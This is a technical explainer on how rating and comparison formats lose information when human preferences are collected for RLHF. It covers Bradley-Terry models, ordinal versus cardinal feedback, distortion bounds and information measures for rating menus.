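# Information loss when human preferences are collected through a limited set of answers

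## What a rater's answer is and where information is lost

Preference data record how people judge an AI system's outputs. Developers collect them to train for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as the helpfulness of a reply or the clarity of a summary. The raters who give these judgments seldom write out what they think. They read one or more outputs and answer a fixed question by picking from a short list, such as this one or that one, thumbs up or thumbs down, or one to five stars. The question and its permitted answers make up the feedback format. The list of answers is the menu, and the number of distinct answers is its granularity.

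A rater may weigh accuracy, brevity and tact against each other with some thought, but can give only one of two answers. Whoever designs the answer format decides how much of that judgment is used in training.

### From answers to a trained model

Preference data is mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides into three steps. First, developers sample outputs from a model and collect people's feedback on them. Next, they fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how favourably people would judge an output. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs earn high predicted scores. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers train language models on good example answers before these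 steps, and the last step usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferences. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that hardly anyone did this for a long time and that interest revived with language models. With or without a reward model, the training data omits whatever a rater thought but could not express through the available answers.

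Casper and colleagues write the collection step as $y = f(H, x, \epsilon)$, where $H$ is the person, $x$ is the example they look at, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $y$ is their answer. The function $f$ can return only the answers the rater is offered.

### The formats in use

In a comparison, a rater judges which of two outputs is better, and sometimes how strongly they prefer it. In a rating, a rater judges one output on an ordered scale. Most formats are comparisons of two or more outputs, or ratings.

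| Format | What the rater judges | Example of a menu | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced comparison | Two replies | A, B | 2 |
| Comparison with a tie | Two replies | A, B, about the same | 3 |
| Comparison with strength | Two replies | A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better | 5 |
| Thumbs | One reply | Up, down | 2 |
| Star or Likert rating | One reply | 1 to 5, or 1 to 7 | 5 or 7 |
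| Best of k | Four replies | The best of the four | 4 |
| Ranking | Four replies | Any order, without ties | 24 |

Researchers still use forced comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators read pairs of research reports side by side and had to choose the one they preferred from each pair. They could also rate their confidence as low, medium or high, but the researchers used these ratings only to flag doubtful pairs for a second look.

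Other sets of answers let the rater decline to choose. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose A, B, tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". Without the fourth label, a rater faced with two wrong answers would have to call them equal or pick one as better. Casper and colleagues call the general problem choice set misspecification, meaning that the options don't cover what the person wants to say. The four-label set still has this problem to a lesser degree, because it uses the same label for "both are wrong" and "I can't tell". Developers also differ in how they use these answers. Kaufmann and colleagues describe some who treat a tie as an even chance for each side, and others who offer a separate "incomparable" answer and then drop the pair. The *ResponseRank* (2025) experiments on MultiPref, a public dataset, left out all ties,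 which made up 26.32% of the annotations.

Some menus let raters record how much better the winner is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants used the five-point menu in the table to compare pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Of the 821 judgments that the researchers kept, 148 were ties. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts such a menu with the eight-point one used for Anthropic's early Claude models, which has no midpoint, so raters must favor one reply. The labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Confidence can differ from strength of preference, because a rater may be quite certain that A is only slightly better.

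Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, report that six well-known training projects, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, used rating scales with between 3 and 19 points. They also observe that typical projects, including Llama 3, merge the graded answers into two or three classes before training the reward model, so collecting answers on a fine scale doesn't guarantee fine-grained training data.

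Ratings seem to convey more information than comparisons because they score each reply separately. The labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also gave seven-point ratings for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with written descriptions of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant. But *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that absolute scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing quality of the samples. Two people can also mean different things by a 4. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that comparisons are easier to give and less prone to bias and inconsistency, but that each one conveys little information.

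Rankings and best-of-k questions collect more information at once than a single pairwise comparison. A ranking of four replies settles six pairwise comparisons, and the rater reads the prompt and its context only once, but ranking is harder work. Raters can also give corrections, demonstrations and written critiques, which aren't limited to a fixed set of answers. The pairwise comparison remains the standard choice, though Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, regard it as a very limited one from this range.

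### How comparisons become scores

A reward model outputs numbers, and comparisons supply only winners. Developers usually bridge the gap with a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives as the common description of preference data. If reply A has score $r_A$ and reply B has score $r_B$, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

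$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If reply A has a score of 2 and reply B has a score of 1, the rater chooses A with probability 0.73. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 raises it to 0.88, and a gap of 0 gives an even chance. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons alone can't distinguish a pair of good replies from a pair of bad ones.

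Fitting the model means using the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap from raters' choices. If raters choose A in 73 cases out of 100, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If they choose A every time, the fitted gap grows without limit unless the developer constrains it. The fit therefore estimates the size of a preference from how often raters contradict each other or themselves, assuming they do so more often when two replies are close. Many datasets have only one answer per pair, as was usual in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, so the reward model has to estimate the gap from similar pairs.

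### A reply with a hidden score

Suppose raters judge an assistant's replies, and each reply has a hidden score $w$ that measures how good it is to the rater. The rater perceives $w$ plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting the standard deviation to 1 means that scores are measured in units of the rater's typical error. Thresholds divide the range of possible perceptions into intervals, one for each available answer, and the rater gives the answer whose interval contains the perception.

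On a five-star menu with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a rater who made no errors would always give four stars to a reply with $w = 0.8$. With the error, the chances of one to five stars are 1.1%, 8.6%, 28.5%, 37.6% and 24.2%. Four stars, the correct answer, is still the most likely, but the rater gives it only slightly more than a third of the time.

In a comparison, the rater perceives each reply with a separate error and picks the one that seems better. A reply whose score is higher by 1 wins with probability 0.76. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a slightly different shape of error, but its probabilities stay within about one percentage point of these when the score gaps are multiplied by 1.2.

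### Where the information goes

Some information is lost before anyone answers, because raters aren't asked for the quantity the developer needs. A team deciding whether a reply is good enough to publish learns nothing useful from knowing that raters preferred it to another reply. For some decisions, the order of the options is provably not enough. Casper and colleagues give a case in which the missing quantity is how much better one option is than the other. Raters always value actions of type A at 1. They value actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook the benefit. Comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, although B averages 4, because a win by 9 points counts for no more than a win by 1. Asking more raters the same question only confirms the wrong choice.

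Information is also lost when the menu merges different perceptions into one answer. On the five-star menu above, a rater who perceives 0.6 and a rater who perceives 1.4 both give four stars. This is quantization, the replacement of a continuous quantity by one of finitely many values. It affects a flawless rater as much as a careless one. The remaining information can be measured in bits or as Fisher information.

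The rest is rater error. A reply worth 0.8 that a tired rater perceives as −0.7 gets two stars. The direct way to observe such errors is to ask the same person the same question twice, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. After three days, ten raters repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden, and they preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better".

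A rater who picks the truly better reply with probability 0.8 will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 0.68. The 68% result is therefore consistent with about one answer in five going to the wrong reply. This calculation treats all pairs as equally hard and ignores raters who moved to a tie on the second occasion. The sample is also small, with 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, so the difference between the two rates could be chance.

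Raters can disagree through error or because they want different things from a summary. Labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the remaining 28% combines both kinds of disagreement.

Some answers may have no stable score behind them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. The participants may not have been paying much attention by then. But if people readily accept a choice they never made, a model with a fixed $w$ plus random error assumes more stability than at least some raters have.

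These losses need different fixes. Asking a new question can recover a quantity the original question missed, changing the answer options can separate perceptions that shared an answer, and repeated answers or better working conditions can reduce rater error. But a single answer rarely shows which loss occurred. When a participant in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose "about the same", the two replies may have seemed equal, they may have differed by less than the participant's idea of "slightly", or each may have been better in its own way, which a question about overall preference can't capture.

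### When a better estimate changes nothing

Estimation error is the distance between an estimated score and the true one. Decision loss is the value a developer gives up by choosing based on raters' answers instead of the true scores. The two can change quite independently, so estimation error can't reliably stand in for decision loss.

Suppose a developer must choose between two replies with true scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Data from a coarse menu of answers produce estimates of 1.4 and 0.9, while data from a finer menu produce estimates of 1.9 and 0.6. The finer menu reduces the average squared error from 0.26 to 0.01, but the developer correctly picks the first reply either way. The decision loss is therefore zero with both menus, and any extra money spent on the finer one did not improve the decision.

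Suppose two replies have true scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and their estimates are 0.94 and 0.96. These estimates are closer to the truth than any of the earlier ones, with an average squared error of 0.0036, but the developer picks the worse reply and loses 0.1. More precise estimates matter when they can change which reply the developer picks, and even then the difference in score may be small.

Training a model is a harder case than choosing between two replies, because training searches for the outputs the reward model scores highest. Casper and colleagues point out that a reward model tends to be inaccurate on outputs unlike those it was trained on, and that the search leads to just such outputs. An error that would be harmless on ordinary replies can therefore do harm when it affects the highest-scoring ones. Lambert makes a related complaint about evaluation, that developers train reward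 models to predict which reply a rater chose, although they want a good final model.

Wu corrupted a growing share of the preference labels and trained reward models of two designs, from 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Corrupting between one-sixth and one-third of the labels was enough to halve the reward signal. The standard accuracy score on pairs of replies barely moved, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen almost no sign of the damage.

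## Deciding what the answers must settle

A developer designing a feedback format first has to decide whether the answers need to be ordinal or cardinal. An ordinal answer gives only an order, such as "A is better than B". A cardinal answer also shows how much better A is, in units that the developer can add up across replies. Offering more answer options doesn't by itself make ordinal answers cardinal.

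### Three prompts and two models

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the difference with two models that answer the same three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, and model B has slightly better style on the other two.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 |
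| Third prompt | B | 0.2 |

Raters who compare the replies prefer B on two prompts out of three, so counting wins selects B. But the sizes of the wins favour A by 100 to 0.4. Training on these comparisons has the same problem, because a large win counts for no more than a small one.

The sizes matter here because the developer has to choose one model or the other. A developer who could use A's reply on the first prompt and B's replies on the rest would need only the order within each prompt. Developers can rarely mix replies this way, because the same parameters produce the replies to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it began. So the run made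 the model worse on some prompts while improving it on others, though some of that damage may have been avoidable.

### Why no method can work from order alone

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal answers can return the most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every possible set of feasible models, however many comparisons the dataset holds. A model is feasible if the network can represent it and it is close enough to the pretrained model.

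The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2. One person values the improvement on prompt 1 at 10 and the improvement on prompt 2 at 1. Another person values them at 1 and 10. Both give the same answer to every comparison, because they agree on which reply is better and differ only in how much it matters. An algorithm therefore receives identical data from either person and returns the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. Further comparisons don't help, since each one adds the same answer to both datasets.

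This result shows that any ordinal method must fail for some preferences, but not how often that happens or how serious the failures are. The proof also assumes that raters always choose the better reply. If raters err more often on close pairs, the frequency of their choices gives some information about how much better one reply is. Whitfill and Slocum object, however, that raters would choose the corrected reply nearly every time, whether the correction fixed a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice.

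They also show that two sets of scores rank all models the same way if and only if one set is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus any amount that depends only on the prompt. To choose between models, a developer therefore needs the differences in score between replies to the same prompt, on a scale that stays the same from prompt to prompt, but not the absolute scores.

### How much value order alone can lose

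In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) quantify the loss in a setting that strongly favors ordinal data. The rater never errs, answers as many comparisons as the developer wants, and can judge new outputs during training. They assume that a language model leaves pretraining with a fixed set of strategies for producing replies, which they call circuits, and that further training changes only which strategy handles which prompt. Some prompts have to share a strategy because the model can't tell all prompts apart.

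The scores below follow the pattern of one of their examples. The model can't tell the three prompts apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total score but never comes first. The Borda rule from voting theory, which here gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, gives A 4 points, C 3 and B 2. Standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule here, so it would choose A. A rule that favoured reliable second places would choose C, but it would fare no better overall. If C scored 0.1 on every prompt, the rankings would be the same and C would be the worst choice.

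Their general theorem shows that, for any pretrained model and training algorithm, some scores leave the trained model worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With a hundred times as many strategies, the bound is ten times as high. The theorem assumes far more prompts than strategies, which is realistic, but it gives no figure for an actual system because nobody knows how many strategies, in this sense, a language model has. Whitfill and Slocum's proof shows only that an algorithm can miss the best model, not by how much.

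Zhao and colleagues suspect that reasoning suffers most. A model that often stops to recheck its work resembles strategy C, since rechecking helps it solve some hard problems but wastes space on easy ones. For each of 50 questions, they paired two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. People might judge differently, and preferring the more direct of two correct answers is hardly a mistake. The harm would come from the accumulated effect on harder questions, which this test didn't measure.

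### Distortion when users want different things

The ratio in that theorem is called distortion, a measure from voting theory. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies it to populations of users who disagree. The paper takes the highest average score a developer could reach if they knew every user's scores, and divides it by the average a training method reaches from comparisons. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that in the worst case the method reaches half of the highest possible average.

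In their setting each user scores every reply between 0 and 1. The user then chooses between two replies with the Bradley-Terry probability, after multiplying the gap by a constant β that sets how reliably choices follow scores. At β = 5, a user who faces the largest possible gap picks the better reply 99.3% of the time. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

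$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with unlimited users. This comes to 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10.

The loss arises because an intense minority can look the same in the data as an indifferent majority. Take β = 5, and suppose that 20% of users score one special reply at 1 and all other replies at 0. The remaining 80% score the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The special reply then averages 0.2 and each of the others 0.08, yet the special reply wins only 50.1% of its comparisons. This is because a gap of 1 is ten times a gap of 0.1, but it moves the chance of winning only about four times as far from even. A tiny change in the split would make the special reply win exactly half the time, and the other replies already tie among themselves. The answers would then look like coin flips whichever reply is the special one, so with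 many replies a method will almost certainly miss it and choose one whose average score is about 2.5 times lower.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO, which behave identically in their analysis, with Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning looks for a mix of replies that no permitted alternative would beat on average. The paper's bounds depend on whether training must keep the model close to a reference version.

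| Method | Distortion without the closeness limit | Distortion with the closeness limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially in β, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

These approximations hold for large β. The bounds without a closeness limit also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between replies from two anonymous models. At worst, another model on the leaderboard could be worth about β times as much to the average user as the top-ranked one.

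The exponential loss in RLHF arises because a Bradley-Terry model can't match a divided population's choices on every pair and has to compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit weights its errors by how often each pair appears in the data. In the bad case, most comparisons involve a reply that the trained model can hardly ever produce, so the fit is accurate for that reply and poor for the two replies the model really has to choose between.

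Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential growth comes from this mismatch between the replies users compare and those the reference model produces. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows with β times a measure of the mismatch, and when the two sets of replies match, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. This is a good reason to draw comparison pairs from the model that the developer is about to train, though doing so doesn't remove the β/2 distortion that every method faces.

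Worst-case distortion can increase when users are more reliable. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that as reliability (β) grows, choices follow the order of the scores more closely and stop reflecting their intensity. With perfectly reliable users, the bound on distortion is infinite. Measured losses can be far smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth simulated perfectly reliable comparisons from the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees, and trained on one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in whichever group of drinkers fared worst. A method that could serve different mixes to different groups reduced this to 1.08.

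The stakes in the coffee test were modest, because both the trained mixes and the benchmark had to stay fairly close to an equal chance for each coffee. Brodkey and colleagues also treated the ratings as true measures of preference strength, which is doubtful for any rating scale. Still, the result fits another of their theorems, which shows that the loss shrinks towards zero as a group's members come to share a favourite. The worst case depends on a population split between strong and weak preferences, so a developer whose users are fairly united is unlikely to face a loss close to it.

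### Asking raters what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters for a price. A rater sees two replies, places the preferred one on top and enters the most they would pay to have it instead of the other, an amount economists call willingness to pay. The researchers also tried a version without money, in which a reference improvement counts as 1 and raters value everything else against it. Their public dataset, CardinalPrefs, pools both kinds of answer.

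Five raters, some undergraduates and some freelancers with labelling experience, gave more than 25,000 of these judgments. The replies came from Chatbot Arena and from an Anthropic dataset of conversations. The raters reported that each judgment took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In one pair with a value of 6.34, the worse reply to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and one was just more formal.

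In training, the developer fits scores so that the gap between two replies' scores is as close as possible to the stated price. Whitfill and Slocum call the version of DPO that does this cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO). On held-out pairs, the squared difference between fitted gaps and stated prices was 55.92% smaller with CDPO than with DPO. Prices that were pure noise would not have produced such an improvement. But the comparison favours CDPO, because only CDPO trains on prices. The prices could also be predictable without measuring real value.

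Their first training experiment is closer to the decision a developer faces. Two models differed on only three prompts, so a rater could judge the replies one prompt at a time and then state which model they preferred overall. CDPO's choice of model matched the rater's in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO's in 83.29%. The two methods chose different models in 48 cases, in which CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as right when a rater is indifferent. They imply 12 cases of indifference. In the other 36, CDPO was right in 32 and DPO in 4.

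This is the best evidence for asking about size, but it has two weaknesses. The same raters supplied the prices and the overall verdicts, so some may have made their verdicts agree with the prices they had just typed. Whitfill and Slocum report that they piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the estimate is probably too favourable.

In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the human raters, supplying exact gaps for CDPO and only the winners for DPO. A language model with 7 billion parameters earned 50% more reward on average with CDPO than with DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps with CDPO than after more than 14,000 with DPO. No human rater can report gaps without error, so the result estimates what perfect cardinal data could add.

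The third experiment used the real prices to train the same language model.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the reply that the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
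| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The three-prompt example predicts this pattern. CDPO wins about as many comparisons as DPO, but gives up some on style to gain some on substance. The differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error. The results also depend heavily on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With a weaker constraint, CDPO favoured the preferred reply 65.0% of the time, against 50.0% for DPO. With a stronger one, both fell to 34.0%, well below chance. CDPO matched or beat DPO on the first three measures at every setting, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

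The prices are also open to doubt because nobody actually paid them. Exaggerating every price by the same factor wouldn't change the choice of model, but uneven exaggeration could, for instance if raters name high prices for safety because they don't have to pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review of economic studies to argue that stated and real payments are broadly similar, but that review can't have covered replies from language models. The method also assumes that a rater values each additional dollar equally, so that an improvement priced at $5 is worth as much to the rater as five improvements priced at $1 each.

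Comparing people is harder still. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by the standard deviation of that rater's prices, which removes the difference between someone who thinks in cents and someone who thinks in tens of dollars. It also removes any real difference in how much two people care. And if a rater happened to get pairs with larger gaps, the division would shrink those gaps. We can't tell from the training data whether this happened, because only one rater judged each pair. On a small separate set that several raters judged, their answers matched about 67% of the time. Five raters are also too few to represent a wider public. The theorem avoids comparing people by treating the preference as the developer's own, but a developer who wants to serve many users still has to compare them.

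Researchers can estimate the strength of a preference from response times instead of asking for a number. *ResponseRank* treats quick choices as signs of a strong preference, and in simulations it recovered the gaps between scores better than a Bradley-Terry fit did. The advantage shrank as the response times became noisier.

### Why a five-point scale is not enough

Whitfill and Slocum rejected ordinary rating scales because one star out of five doesn't mean a fifth of the value of five stars. The labels are ordered, but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal.

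A rater who makes no errors uses the same five-star menu as before, on which four stars begin at 0.5 and five at 1.5. Model A's two replies score 2.8 and 0.4, so they get five stars and three. Model B's replies both score 0.6 and get four stars each. The models tie at eight stars, although the scores add up to 3.2 for A and 1.2 for B. If the rater instead gives five stars only above 3, A's total falls to seven and B wins.

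Comparisons that also record the strength of a preference have the same weakness. In the medical example, suppose "much better" counts as 2 points and "slightly better" as 1. Model A gets 2 points for avoiding the dangerous error, and model B gets 2 for its style. One more stylistic improvement would put B ahead.

Statistical models can relax the assumption of equal steps between answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats graded answers as ordered categories and estimates the thresholds between them from the data. Its predictions fall within one category of the rater's answer about 85% of the time. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) takes the same approach when people show how strong a preference is by placing more or fewer cards between two options. Its thresholds can be unevenly spaced, because a person's preference isn't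 necessarily twice as strong when they place four cards as when they place two.

Estimated thresholds make graded answers more useful, but the unit of measurement then depends on an assumption about rater error, such as the bell-shaped logistic distribution in the card model. The top category also still has no upper limit. If "much better" begins at a gap of 5, improvements of 6 and 100 get the same answer, however well the developer estimates the threshold.

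### Which kind of answer a decision needs

The right kind of data depends on what the developer will do with it. These questions usually settle the matter:

- Is the choice only between replies to the same prompt? If so, and if the developer will simply use the best reply, order is enough. Comparisons suit this case well.

- Does the decision depend on an absolute standard, such as whether a reply is good enough to publish? Then even exact gaps between replies aren't enough, and the developer needs ratings against a fixed description of what is acceptable.

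- Will an improvement on one prompt cost something on another? This is the usual situation in training, and here the developer needs sizes on a common scale.

- Will training penalise distance from a reference model? *The Sign Estimator* (2025) points out that two sets of scores with the same order lead to the same best model without such a penalty, but generally not with one. Suppose a reference model gives two replies equal probability and the penalty has a weight of 1. The best trained model then gives the better reply a probability of 73% if the gap is 1, and 95% if the gap is 3. Sizes therefore matter even for a single prompt.

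- Are the gaps either serious or trivial? Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to call a tie unless one reply is significantly better. In the medical example both stylistic prompts would become ties, and model A would win by one to nil. The instruction works less well when gaps of middling size are common. If the two stylistic improvements were worth 30 each, raters would probably report all three differences, and B would win although A was worth more.

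- Whose preferences count? For a single developer, or for users who mostly share a favourite, order may lose little. If a minority cares intensely about something that leaves the majority nearly indifferent, the developer needs sizes that are comparable between people, which are the hardest data to get.

- How many answers need a size? Often only a few. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a fixed constant, however many strategies there are, if it can add some cardinal questions to the rankings. The number of these questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. A developer could therefore collect ordinary comparisons for most pairs and ask for a price, or a flag on especially poor replies, on a small share of them.

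## Measuring how much one answer reveals

The two standard measures of how much a rater's answer reveals are bits and Fisher information. Bits suit questions with a few possible solutions, such as which of two replies is better. Fisher information suits estimating a score that can lie anywhere on a continuous scale. Both measures deal with a single score, and value vectors need their own error bounds.

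### Bits

One answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. The limit is 1 bit for thumbs up or down, 2.32 bits for a five-star rating and 4.58 bits for a ranking of four replies. An answer reaches this limit only if all the options are equally likely beforehand and the rater never errs.

Suppose a rater compares replies A and B, each is equally likely to be the better one, and the rater picks the better one with probability $p$. One answer then carries

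$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. $H(p)$ is the binary entropy of $p$, which here measures the doubt that remains after the rater has answered. The answer carries about 0.03 bits at $p = 0.60$, 0.19 at $p = 0.75$ and 0.53 at $p = 0.90$. Even a rater who is right nine times out of ten delivers only about half a bit, because the developer can't tell which of the ten answers is wrong. At $p = 0.8$, which fits the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an answer carries about 0.28 bits.

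An answer provides less information if the developer could have guessed it. If A is better in 90% of pairs, perhaps because it always comes from a much stronger model, an answer from a rater with $p = 0.75$ provides 0.07 bits instead of 0.19.

Measuring information in bits also shows when rater error limits it more than the menu does. Suppose the replies' scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same as the rater's error. A rater who could report their exact perception would convey only half a bit about the score. Thumbs with a threshold at 0 convey 0.28 bits, and the running example's five-star menu conveys 0.44. Five stars can convey at most 2.32 bits in principle, but here adding more stars would gain at most another 0.06. More reliable raters would raise all of these figures except the 2.32-bit maximum.

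A second answer to the same comparison adds less information than the first, because it partly repeats what the first revealed. At $p = 0.75$, one answer carries 0.19 bits, and two independent answers together carry 0.33 bits.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down the score behind it. The usual model for ratings is the ordered probit, the running example's model of a score $w$, a normal error and fixed thresholds. Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, use the same model for product ratings, with customers' differing tastes in place of rater error. One answer from a menu of $k$ has information

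$$I(w) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} \frac{\left[\phi(a_{s-1}) - \phi(a_s)\right]^2}{\Phi(a_s) - \Phi(a_{s-1})}, \qquad a_s = \theta_s - w.$$

$a_s$ is the position of threshold $\theta_s$ relative to the score, so $a_{s-1}$ and $a_s$ are the ends of the interval for answer $s$. The outermost thresholds are $\theta_0 = -\infty$ and $\theta_k = +\infty$. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\phi(x)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $x$.

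The denominator is the probability that the rater gives answer $s$. The expression in brackets is the rate at which this probability changes as the score rises. Squaring it makes a fall in probability count as much as a rise. Dividing by the probability gives more weight to changes in rare answers, since a move from 2% to 4% is easier to detect than a move from 50% to 52%.

Observing the perception directly would give an information of 1, so $I(w)$ is the fraction that remains after rounding the perception to one of the answers on the menu. After $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the estimated score is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,I(w)}$.

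When a reply's score lies exactly on the threshold, thumbs up and thumbs down each have probability 0.5 and the curve has height $\phi(0) = 0.399$, so the sum is $2 \times 0.399^2 / 0.5 = 2/\pi$, or about 0.64. For a reply two standard deviations above the threshold, the sum is 0.13, so estimating its score equally well takes about five times as many answers.

Fisher information is highest where raters split evenly, because an even split locates a score well. The bits here measure something different, which is how much a comparison shows about which reply is better, and a 50% result doesn't show that. If a reply on the threshold improved by half a standard deviation, its share of thumbs up would rise from 50% to 69%. For a reply two standard deviations higher, the same improvement would raise the share from 97.7% to 99.4%, which a developer could easily miss. Bits are therefore the better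 measure for a developer who only has to pick the winner of a pair, and Fisher information is better for one who has to place replies on a scale.

### What a good menu keeps

Rounding a perception to a menu answer is the same operation as converting an analogue signal to digital form, and the mathematics carries over. Consider a reply at $w = 0$, so that the perception is a standard normal variable. Let $p_s$ be the probability of answer $s$, and let $m_s$ be the average of the perceptions that lead to it. As Wu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal binning of continuous traits*, derive in their work on scoring dairy cattle,

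$$m_s = \frac{\phi(\theta_{s-1}) - \phi(\theta_s)}{p_s}.$$

Each term of the Fisher formula is then $p_s m_s^2$. Adding these terms gives the variance that remains if every perception is replaced by the average for its answer. The perception started with a variance of 1. The variance that is missing is the mean squared difference between a perception and its replacement, which is the squared rounding error $D$. So

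$$I(0) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} p_s m_s^2 = 1 - D.$$

With thumbs, for example, the average perception is 0.798 behind a thumbs up and −0.798 behind a thumbs down. Squaring either gives 0.64, and the rounding error is 0.36. The result also holds at any other score if the thresholds are measured from that score.

The best menu of a given size is therefore the one with the smallest rounding error. Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and made numerical recommendations for normally distributed data. In *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, Max (1960) computed the best thresholds for signals. At the optimum, each threshold lies halfway between the averages of the two groups it separates.

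| Answers | Best thresholds | Squared rounding error | Share kept at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.64 |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 0.190 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 0.118 | 0.88 |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 0.080 | 0.92 |
| 7 | ±0.28, ±0.87, ±1.61 | 0.044 | 0.96 |

Wu and Rosa's team get the same shares for three, four and five answers, to two decimals, although they require the inner intervals to be equally wide. Equal spacing adds very little error. When Max also forced the replacement values to be evenly spaced, the error with five answers rose from 0.080 to 0.082.

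Most of the gain comes from the first few answers. A third answer adds 17 percentage points to the share of information kept, and a fifth adds less than 4. With five answers, the best thresholds put about 30% of perceptions in the middle answer and about 11% in each end answer.

### Where the thresholds lie

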